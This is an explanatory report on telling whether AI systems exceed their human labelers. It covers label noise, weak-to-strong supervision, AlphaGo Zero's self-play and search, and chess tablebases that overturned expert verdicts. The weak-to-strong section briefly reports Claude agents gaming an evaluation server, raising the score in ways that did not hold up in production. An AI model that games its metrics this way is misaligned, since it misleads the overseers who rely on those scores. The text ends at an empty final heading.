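# How AI systems were shown to be better than the experts who taught them, and whether ethics allows the same test

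## Why agreement with human labels cannot show that a model is better than its labelers

Many artificial intelligence systems learn from human judgments. Usually, people look at many cases, such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, and write down an answer for each. A program, called the model, then adjusts its internal settings until its answers come close to theirs. Developers often test the finished model by counting how often it matches human answers on cases left out of its training. This works well enough while the model is worse than the people. Once the model is better, the count becomes misleading, because the model disagrees with the human answer both when it corrects a human mistake and when it makes a mistake of its own.

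Researchers in chess, Go and medicine have seen programs contradict experts, and had to find out which side was wrong. They settled some of these disputes with evidence other than more expert opinion. People now also train and grade language models on moral questions, where it is unclear whether such evidence exists.

A label is a human judgment about a case that developers use to train or grade a model, and a labeler is the person who gives it. Suppose a fruit wholesaler wants a program that classifies avocados as ripe or unripe from photographs. Employees label several thousand photographs "ripe" or "not ripe". These labels can be wrong, and anyone can check one by cutting the avocado open. Ground truth is the fact that a judgment is about, or a record of that fact that does not rely on the disputed judgment. Here it is the state of the flesh, or a record of what people found when they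 cut the avocados open.

The reference standard is the set of answers the tester grades the model against, whether or not those answers are correct. The wholesaler could use either the employees' marks or the list from the cutting table as the reference standard, though only the list records the ground truth. Medicine uses the term more narrowly. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reserves it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. Machine-learning papers also use the term "gold labels", which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain as the "true" answers, typically produced by expert consensus or extensive quality control. That usage conflates ground truth with human judgment,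 since a consensus of experts is still a set of human judgments.

Superhuman means more accurate or stronger than the best humans at a stated task, by a stated measure. Authors have often used the word more loosely. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticized claims of superhuman performance on tests of language understanding. It found problems in the test data, the measures and the human answers, and concluded that the claims had no firm basis at the time, though the evidence did not support the opposite claim either.

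### A worked example

Take 1,000 avocados. The labelers are right about 85% of them and the model about 92%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to go wrong on a fruit that the labelers misjudged than on any other. Then the model and the label are both right on 782 avocados. The model is right and the label wrong on 138. The label is right and the model wrong on 68. On the last 12 both are wrong, and because the question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers match. The share of cases on which the model agrees with the labels is therefore

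0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.794, or 79.4%.

A perfect model would do little better, scoring 85%, because it would match the labels only when they are right. A model that reproduced the labelers' answers, mistakes included, would score 100%. The table compares these scores with those the same models would get if somebody cut the fruit. It also includes a second labeler, who is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently.

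| | Agreement with the labels | Accuracy against the cut fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the labelers | 100% | 85% |
| Perfect model | 85% | 100% |
| The 92% model | 79.4% | 92% |
| Second labeler | 74.5% | 85% |

The model that copies the labelers ranks first when models are graded on agreement with the labels, and last, tied with the labelers, when they are graded on the correct answers. The 92% model scores more than 20 points below the copy on the first measure and 7 points above it on the second. Grading on the labels gives the 92% model 206 errors, but in 138 of those cases, about two in three, the model is right and the labelers are wrong.

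Studies have found a similar proportion in practice. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, ran GPT-4 and other language models of that generation on samples from four datasets in which labelers had judged whether a text was factually consistent with its source. When the models' combined confidence in an answer other than the label was above 95%, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Between 6% and 21% of the labels in the samples were wrong, and correcting them raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. The experts who decided these cases were two of the paper's authors, so the finding still depends on human judgment, though of a more careful kind. In physics, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 questions, drawn from four tests, for which graders had rejected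 every answer from the language model GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists attributed 12 of these failures to the model and the rest to faulty questions, answer keys or grading.

A model that agrees with the labels more often than the labels are correct must be matching some of their errors. If the labels are right 85% of the time, a model can match correct labels on at most 85% of cases, so any agreement beyond that comes from matching wrong ones. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn, estimates that its own labels are 97.1% accurate and notes that a score much above that would mean agreeing with labeler error. The estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from 197 clips that one listener checked, and the best model in the paper scored only 86.13%.

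### What assumptions can add

An agreement score does carry some information about accuracy, and a little algebra shows how much. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general relation for human graders who make mistakes. Let θ be the share of the model's answers that are truly correct. Let *s* be the chance that the humans accept an answer when it is correct, and α the chance that they accept it when it is wrong. The observed score is then

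*r* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ).

In the avocado example *s* is 0.85 and α is 0.15, which gives 79.4% again. The relation also runs backwards:

θ = (*r* − α) / (*s* − α).

With the same numbers, this is (0.794 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.92, the model's true accuracy. So a tester who knows how often the labelers err, and in what way, can calculate the model's true accuracy from its agreement with their labels. But measuring *s* and α requires a record of the ground truth, independent of the labelers' answers, for at least a sample of cases. Otherwise the tester has to assume the values.

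The most important assumption is independence. A model that learned from the labels may well have picked up the labelers' mistakes along with their knowledge, and then α is higher than 0.15. Suppose the model repeats all 150 of the labelers' mistakes and adds 206 of its own. It still agrees with the labels on 794 of the 1,000 avocados, but it is right about only 644. At the other extreme, a model that repeats none of their mistakes and also scores 79.4% is right about 944. If the tester knows only that the labels are 85% accurate, a model that scores 79.4% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 64.4% to 94.4%, a range that includes the labelers' own 85%.

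The FDA reached the same conclusion about diagnostic tests. A new test will agree poorly with the older method it is compared with if the new test is better, but also if the older method is fairly accurate and the new test is bad. The FDA says there is "no statistical solution" to determining which is the case. It advises manufacturers in this position to report the figures as percent agreement and to avoid the terms for diagnostic accuracy.

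Labels that contain mistakes can still put models in the right order. When two models have the same *s* and the same α, and *s* is the larger, the more accurate model gets the higher score, which is why the perfect model beats the 92% model in both columns of the table. The order reverses only when one model shares more of the labelers' mistakes than another, as the copy does. In practice the effect seems to be moderate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-scored 103 image-recognition models on a set of difficult photographs after correcting wrong labels, and found that the corrections changed accuracy more than rankings, with the ten best models moving by up to two places under strict scoring. The best model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because on those photographs it had matched a label for something that was not in the picture.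 Its score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Real models therefore seem to correct some wrong labels and reproduce others, whereas the example treats these separately.

### Better than whom?

A model can be "better than its labelers" in at least three senses, and evidence for one may not support another. It may be more accurate than a single labeler, such as one picked at random, or more accurate than the labelers' pooled answer, such as their majority vote. It may also be superhuman, meaning more accurate than any human.

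The avocado model is right 92% of the time, which is better than a single labeler at 85% but not better than three labelers together. If three such labelers err independently and vote, their majority is right 93.9% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one person's mistake. With five labelers, the figure is 97.3%. Being superhuman does not make a model better than a group of labelers. If the best avocado judge in the world is right 90% of the time, the model is superhuman but still less accurate than a majority vote of three ordinary employees.

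Labels alone can provide some evidence of whether a model is better than its labelers only when the comparison is with a single labeler. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can exceed the rate at which labelers agree with one another, which many researchers have treated as a ceiling. They had two artificial labelers apply the same rule with a good deal of random error and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their answers. The model then agreed with the labelers better than they agreed with each other, by 0.67 to 0.58 on F1, a common score that runs from 0 to 1. The last two rows of the table show the same pattern, with the 92% model scoring 79.4% and a second labeler scoring 74.5%. A model that outscores a new labeler may well be the more accurate of the two, but it may also just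 be more typical of the group.

Calderon and colleagues built a formal test on this comparison. It sets aside one labeler at a time and compares how closely a language model's answers and the absent labeler's match those of the remaining labelers. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model of the time passed. They wanted to justify using a model in place of a hired labeler, and closeness to the group is a sensible measure for that. But they also prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, the best possible model by their measure is the one that always gives the labelers' majority vote, so the test cannot show that a model is more accurate than that vote.

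In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) tried to infer accuracy from agreement. They use "superhuman" to mean better than the average labeler, a weaker sense than this report's. The labelers' average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement among them, if one labeler being right never makes another less likely to be right. The model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the pooled label, if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one when the pooled label is wrong. If the model's minimum exceeds the labelers' maximum, the model is better than the average labeler. With three avocado labelers, the method just succeeds. In the tighter of its two versions, which ignores each labeler's agreement with himself, the labelers' maximum is the square root of 0.745, or 86.3%, and the model agrees with the majority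 vote on 86.9% of cases. On a real test of whether one sentence follows from another, the stricter version put the average labeler's accuracy at no more than 90.4%, and the best model Xu and colleagues examined scored 91.9%.

The method can fail when the proviso about the model does not hold. Suppose a fifth of the avocados are ripe fruit of a variety that stays green, and each labeler recognizes these as ripe only 30% of the time but judges all the others correctly. The average labeler is then right 86% of the time. In a large panel, the majority is wrong about every green-skinned ripe fruit, so the majority vote is right only 80% of the time. A model that copies the vote agrees with it perfectly, while the method gives about 95.7% as the labelers' maximum accuracy. By this method, the copy would count as better than the average labeler, although it is worse. The model errs wherever the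 majority errs, and this cannot be detected from the labels. Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held in two small picture-counting tasks where they knew the right answers, and they recommend collecting some true answers wherever possible to check. That is good advice, but it requires ground truth, which the method was meant to avoid needing.

The remaining options all use evidence other than the labels. A computer can solve some chess endings completely and so prove which moves are right. Two players who disagree about a position in Go can play it out and score the result under the rules. A biopsy, a patient's own report or a later illness can show whether a doctor or a model read a scan correctly. Where none of these is available, a second, more careful panel of experts can review the disputed cases, which helps with careless mistakes but less with mistakes that the whole profession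 shares. How much each kind of evidence can settle depends partly on whether it covers every case and whether it is independent of the judgment in dispute.

Ethics is the hard case because it is unclear what could check a moral judgment the way cutting open an avocado checks its label. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, observes that ordinary labeling practice assumes a ground truth exists. That assumption is safe for an avocado, but less safe when the question is whether a remark is hateful. In tasks of that sort, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement among labelers often reflects multiple meanings rather than error. Moral questions raise even more doubt about whether a ground truth exists. Even if there is a fact about whether a particular lie was wrong, it is hard to say how anyone could check it without making another moral judgment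 of the kind in dispute.

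## How a system can become more accurate than the people who taught it

A model that learns from human labels does not have to repeat the mistakes in them. If the labelers make different mistakes, training can average out many of them. Other systems learn from results, such as who won a game, so they depend less on anyone's opinion. A system can also improve on a first judgment by working out what would follow from it, which computer scientists call search.

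### Averaging

Suppose that five employees judge each avocado, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are. There are 10 ways for exactly three to be right, 5 ways for exactly four and one way for all five, so the majority's accuracy is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942, or 94.2%.

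A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be 14 points more accurate than any of its labelers.

Now suppose that all five employees follow the same mistaken rule, which gives the wrong answer on 10% of the fruit. They all get that fruit wrong, so the majority cannot be right more than 90% of the time, however many people vote. If each employee is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the remaining fruit. The majority of five is then right on 98.8% of the remaining fruit, or 89.0% of all the fruit, so hiring more employees could add at most one percentage point.

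Training can have the same effect as a vote even when each case has only one label. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Who Said What* by taking correctly labeled pictures of handwritten digits and replacing some of the labels with wrong digits chosen at random. With half the labels wrong, the network misread 2.29% of new digits, against 1.01% when all the labels were correct. With 80% wrong, it misread 8.23%. The network could still learn to read most digits because the errors were scattered. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, a picture of a 3 was labeled "3" 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits only about 9% of the time, so "3" was still the most common label for pictures of a 3. If every 1 had instead been labeled "7", the network would have learned to read every 1 as a 7. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels with 80% random errors carry about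 as much information as 1,150 correct labels.

Experts' errors lie somewhere between these extremes. In the same paper, Guan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two experts gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and experts who graded an image again later agreed with their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time. A network that learned from the doctors' average opinion graded 23.83% of the test images wrongly. Training a network to predict each doctor's grade separately, then averaging the predictions, lowered the error to 21.86%. Learning how much weight to give each doctor lowered it further, to 20.58%. The weighting favors reliable doctors, but also those whose mistakes differ from everyone else's, because they add more information to the average.

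Guan and colleagues compared the networks only with one another, so these figures do not show that the network was better than the doctors. Their reference standard also came from experts. Three retina specialists graded every test image and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. A mistake common to the whole profession could therefore have affected both the training and the test.

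In chess, game results measure a program's strength without relying on anyone's opinion. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in online games, leaving out all players rated above a chosen limit. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they almost always played the move they gave the highest probability. When a network instead chose moves at random, in the proportions it had learned, it played like a mixture of its teachers and repeated their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, such a mixture can never beat the best player in it. Always choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the players. For the network trained on the weakest players, this raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage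 points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players blunder in different places.

The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in the games of stronger players and suggest that this makes a vote less useful. They also stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

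In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when experts' errors are not independent. They trained language models on texts that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made unrelated mistakes, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly. A simple vote fails when most people share a misconception, but the model can still learn the right answer if people write more about the subjects they know, so that correct statements outnumber mistaken ones. With enough experts who did this, each knowing as little as 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfect.

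Questions that required combining facts from different experts were harder. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

### Weak supervisors and stronger models

A model may also begin with knowledge that its labelers lack. Language models first learn from very large amounts of text, so the labels they receive afterwards may only need to indicate which task to perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, tested this by putting a small model in the place of the human labelers. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained the larger model on correct answers instead, to find out how well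 it could do, and called this score the ceiling. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40%. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The "ground truth" there was itself a set of human preferences, so even the ceiling measured agreement with people.

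The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not help on every task, and it can only help where the student's confident answers tend to be right.

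More training on weak labels can make a student copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. In an artificial task, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) used a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate. With 75 labels the student did about as well as the supervisor, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000 it improved at first, then got worse as training continued. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the right moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but they needed the correct answers to know when to stop. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also advises against excessive training and concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably good. *Trust Functions* (2026), which is about learning when to trust a weak supervisor, notes that students still fall short of models trained on correct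 labels.

AI agents doing the research themselves achieved a much higher figure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of its Claude model then worked on the problem for five more days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents could use an evaluation server to score their work. They also found ways to raise the score that Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared in production. The 97% therefore shows what agents can achieve when they can measure their progress, which people supervising a superhuman model may be unable to do.

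Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simplified class of models that in general nobody can tell from the labels alone whether weak supervision will help. They construct two situations in which the cases, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical and only the truth differs. A student trained by a given supervisor is more accurate than that supervisor in one situation and less accurate in the other. Disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the errors they all share. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels.

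### Learning from results

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the game of Go to compare learning from people with learning from results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two programs with the same neural network design. One learned to predict the moves in amateur games from an online server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned by self-play, meaning from the results of games against itself.

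For each position in a game, AlphaGo Zero's network produces a set of move probabilities, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*. The program then searches ahead, in a way described below, and arrives at improved move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to reduce

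(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*,

plus a small term that keeps its internal settings from growing too large. The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when it gave low probability to the moves that the search preferred. Human opinion enters neither part.

The first choice of the network trained on human games matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, and it defeated the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training. Grading the two on agreement with professionals would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher.

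Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but their table lists a larger average squared error for that network (0.207) than for AlphaGo Zero's (0.177). If the table is right, AlphaGo Zero's network was better at judging professionals' positions even though it was worse at predicting their moves.

A program that starts by learning from human games can become much stronger than the people who played them if it then learns from results. AlphaGo Master learned from human games and then from self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero, which did not learn from human games, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the score does not isolate the effect of the human games.

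Gerald Tesauro had made a similar change in backgammon decades earlier. His Neurogammon, described in 1990, learned from experts' judgments of moves, while his TD-Gammon, described in 1994, learned by playing against itself. After each move, TD-Gammon adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence its estimates of earlier positions. Tesauro called the outcome "master-level play". People had still contributed some knowledge, because TD-Gammon's inputs included hand-designed features, as Silver and colleagues point out. In medicine, researchers have made a comparable change by training a model of knee X-rays on patients' reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades.

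### Search

A chess player may dislike a sacrifice at first, then work out that it wins the queen three moves later. The later position is easier to judge, so looking ahead can correct a poor first impression without any new lesson from a teacher.

For each move during training, AlphaGo Zero follows about 1,600 lines of play from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. When a line reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there. In a match, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

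Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's strength using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The same fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched. Search also improved the network, which learned during training to prefer the moves that search had chosen. The better network then made the next search stronger.

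AlphaGo Zero's network plays worse without search than the full program does, which undermines one argument about human error. Gavin, a blogger, argued that even the best humans must choose an inferior move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far beyond human level and disagrees with professionals on about half their moves. But the agreement figure comes from the network without search, which was slightly weaker than the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Several moves in a position may also be equally good, so a professional who chooses differently from the network has not necessarily made a mistake. Gavin himself conceded that the argument also wrongly treats the moves of a game as independent of one another.

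The accuracy of a search's evaluations limits how well it can choose moves. If a network that learned from human opinions evaluates the positions, the search will find moves that lead to positions people rate highly, including positions they overrate. AlphaGo Zero could correct errors in its evaluations because every game it played ended in a win or a loss.

### What each route needs

Averaging works only if the labelers' errors are at least partly independent. An organization can try to arrange this by choosing people with different training, but it needs some correct answers to check whether this worked.

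A system can learn from results only if someone can record the outcome without asking the people whose judgment is in question. It also needs many outcomes, because a single result is weak evidence about any one decision. A player can lose a game despite a hundred good moves. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training.

Search needs a simulator, a way to work out what an action would lead to without taking it. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect one in the rules of Go, which determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the final score. A model can learn from a hospital's records of what happened to its patients, but the hospital has no comparable way to work out what would have happened to them under a different treatment.

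## Exhaustive proof: chess endgame tablebases and the theory they corrected

The rules of chess give a computer a perfect simulator, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. When only a few pieces are left on the board, a computer can work out the result of every possible position with those pieces, assuming that both players always choose the best move. The complete table of results is called a tablebase. Chess experts had been publishing verdicts on such endings for centuries, and tablebases let people check those verdicts against the right answers.

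### How a computer solves an ending

The method is retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. For the ending of king and queen against king, the computer first lists every possible position. Because many positions are rotations or reflections of one another, it needs only ten squares for the lone king, at most 60 for the other king and at most 62 for the queen, which makes at most 37,200 arrangements. It lists each arrangement twice, once with each player to move.

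1. Mark as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated.
2. Mark as won every position in which the player to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark as lost every position in which the player has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new. All the remaining positions are draws.

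Each round reaches positions one step further from checkmate, so the computer can also record how long every win takes. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, and a pawn promotion leads to one with different pieces, so the computer must solve those endings first.

The last step follows from the others. A player in an unmarked position has no winning move, or step 2 would have marked the position as won. If the player is stalemated, with no legal move but not in check, the game is drawn immediately. Otherwise, at least one move must lead to another unmarked position, or step 3 would have marked the position as lost. The opponent then faces the same situation, so both players can avoid losing for as long as the game lasts.

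A tablebase is a proof because every win it lists has been traced to checkmate against every possible defence. A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves, usually has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate who is better. Anyone can check a tablebase entry against the entries for positions one move away, and a second program can check the whole table this way.

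The programs that build the tables can still contain mistakes. *Rook versus Bishop* (Müller and Haworth, 2013) points out that the first table for an ending with six pieces, computed by van den Herik and colleagues in 1987, had a few errors in rare positions. Shortcuts can also cause errors. *Op1*, a 2026 article from the free chess website Lichess, explains that a table computed without the rare promotions of a pawn to a rook, bishop or knight will contain some wrong results. Including these promotions can take much more computation. One ending with eight pieces requires the solutions of 175 endings, compared with 8 if pawns only become queens. But finding and correcting such errors only requires applying the rules again.

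### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published an analysis of king and two bishops against king and knight. They concluded that the defender could draw by getting the knight near a corner with the king beside it. They considered this position a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the attacker cannot break down.

Later writers accepted this verdict. Reuben Fine's *Basic Chess Endings* (1941), a standard manual, gave a more general rule that a player without pawns must be at least a rook ahead to force a win. Two bishops against a knight is an advantage of less than a rook, and Fine did not list this ending among the exceptions. The ending arose in the 1961 world championship match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal, and Tal won with the bishops. But Tal moved first in the ending. If Botvinnik had moved first, he could have reached Kling and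 Horwitz's fortress, so the game did not test their verdict.

John Roycroft, an expert on composed endgames, questioned the verdict in 1972. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, settled the question in 1983 with a complete table. The bishops can eventually break the fortress, and they always win except in a few positions where the defender can draw immediately. They can need up to 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate.

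That length probably explains why analysts missed the win. An analyst can show that a position is won by finding one good move for the attacker at each turn, whatever the defender plays, but showing that it is drawn requires ruling out everything the attacker could try. Kling and Horwitz had found no win, which is weaker evidence of a draw when a win may take dozens of moves.

Before 1983, anyone who judged a program by the manuals would have marked it wrong for calling this ending a win. Even after the table was computed, the mistake remained in the 2003 edition of Fine's book, revised by the grandmaster Pal Benko, which said that a player without pawns generally needs to be a rook ahead to win.

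### Knowing the result without understanding it

A player can know that an ending is won and still fail to win it. Players had long known that king and queen win against king and rook. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against a computer that defended perfectly. A table showed that he could win from his starting position in 31 moves, but after 45 he had made so little progress that he could no longer win within the 50 allowed. He studied the ending and tried another position later that month, capturing the rook on the 50th move. In 2001, the grandmaster Peter Svidler failed to win the same ending against Boris Gelfand from a position that perfect play wins in 13 moves.

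A tablebase can confirm that a move wins without giving a reason that a player could use in the next position, so people can verify that a position is won well before they understand how to win it. Some of the longest wins seem to have no reason people can recognize. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through wins of more than 200 moves, thought a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner would. Players can learn other wins with practice, as Browne did, and at least one tournament player has broken down the Kling and Horwitz fortress in a real game.

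### How often human theory was wrong

Tablebases overturned other verdicts too. A queen and bishop can usually beat two rooks, in up to 85 moves, though theorists had thought they could not. Nearly all the puzzles that composers had based on the old verdict turned out to be unsound. A queen can also usually beat two bishops, an endgame once thought to be a draw, though it can take 71 moves.

In both cases, analysts had called a win a draw. Players made the opposite error about a queen and two pawns, on the g- and h-files, against a lone queen. They assumed that the two extra pawns would win, but the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out in 2005 that the ending is usually drawn if the defending king is well placed.

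Karsten Müller and Haworth describe how one of Müller's own claims was corrected. He had repeatedly written that a certain arrangement with a bishop and two pawns was a fortress against a rook and two pawns. Jonathan Hawkins showed in 2012 that the rook can win, in some lines by trading a pair of pawns. Such a trade usually helps the defender because it leaves the attacker with fewer pawns to promote, but here it begins a maneuver that may take another 50 moves to force a decisive capture or promotion.

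Human theory was more reliable than these cases may suggest. According to Müller and Haworth, analysts very seldom have to reverse the verdict on an important position. This is an expert impression, since they do not count how many verdicts the tables confirmed, but some good examples support it. In 1847 Howard Staunton judged that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, while one bishop and two knights only draw. He was right about both, although the win can take 68 moves, slightly longer than the longest win with two bishops against a knight. Kling and Horwitz also judged the ending with one bishop and two knights correctly in 1851, the year of their famous mistake.

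Tables have also shown which of two experts was right. In one ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, Mark Dvoretsky, a respected trainer, thought the rook should always win. Jan Timman's 1981 analysis had identified where the defending king would be safe. The table for this ending supports Timman. The player with the rook wins 81% of positions when it is their move, but only 39% when it is the defender's.

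Timman had reached this ending in a tournament game in 1979. His opponent, Dragoljub Velimirović, could have drawn until his 68th move, when he put his king on the wrong square. From there, the table gives Timman a win, with 36 moves before the first capture. Velimirović resigned 35 moves later, and in that time each player's inaccuracies added up to no more than nine moves. So strong players' errors in endings often change the length of the game but not its result, though a single bad move can still lose the game.

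### The fifty-move rule

Players can disagree about whether a position is won because they use different rules. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rule prevents someone from playing on indefinitely in the hope that a tired opponent will blunder. Ruy López, a Spanish player, introduced it in his 1561 book. Later writers suggested other limits, including 24 and 60 moves.

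People once believed that fifty moves were enough for every win. When analysts found exceptions in the early twentieth century, FIDE, the international chess federation, began to allow more moves. From 1928, players had twice as many moves as analysts thought an ending required. For a rook and bishop against a rook, the limit was 132 moves, because analysts thought the longest win took 66. It actually takes 59. After Thompson's tables revealed more long wins, FIDE allowed 75 moves for six endings in the late 1980s, including two bishops against a knight. The list could have kept growing as computers solved larger endings, and in 1992 FIDE returned to fifty moves for all endings. The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves.

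Today, a defender facing the longest wins with two bishops against a knight can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Chess players call this a "cursed win". The same position can still be a real win in correspondence chess, whose federation lets players claim a result from a tablebase of up to seven pieces without applying the rule.

The pieces on the board may not determine the result on their own, because the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move also matters. At the World Rapid Championship in 2024, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmating Alexander Donchenko when Donchenko claimed a draw. The arbiter counted exactly fifty moves and agreed.

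People chose fifty as the move limit, and a different limit would turn some wins into draws or some draws into wins. Once the limit is set, though, the result of a position no longer depends on anyone's opinion, and a computer can build a table for whichever rule is in force. FIDE can also use a table to count the wins that a limit would eliminate. Whether shorter games justify losing those wins depends on what players want from chess.

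### Grading engines against the answers

Researchers can use tablebases to measure how often an engine makes a mistake in the endgame. They cannot do this for openings and middlegames because, according to a talk from the University of Alberta (2024), perfect play there is unknown. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, graded Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, on three- and four-piece endings. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, made a larger comparison that added Stockfish, another leading engine, and some five-piece endings.

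They gave the engines more than 18 million won and drawn positions and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. At first, each engine had to choose its move using only its neural network, without searching ahead.

| Positions | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
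| Rook against lone king, won | 0% | 0.1% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, drawn | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6% | 4.6% |

An error rate of 1.47% adds up over a long win, which requires many correct moves in a row. An engine with that chance of a mistake at each of 30 moves would spoil about 36% of its wins. Some of the mistakes also look strange to a person. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish rarely went wrong, but 87% of its mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, and a human player would usually just take the pawn.

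These figures understate how well the engines play in practice. Sadmine and colleagues had limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, about the level of the best human players and well below its full strength. When they let both engines examine up to 400 positions before each move, still far fewer than normal, mistakes fell sharply in all four groups of positions tested. The test also drew on all possible positions, not just those that occur in games, so it included many that no sensible player would reach.

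Engines now search so well that access to tablebases adds little to their overall strength. In a forum thread, *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), one user reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version without tables finished 1.26 rating points behind, less than the margin of error of 1.46. That figure is an average over whole games, most of which do not depend on a difficult ending, so it is compatible with Müller and Haworth's 2013 finding that engines without tablebases still missed some of the wins in the particular endings they studied.

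### Eight pieces and beyond

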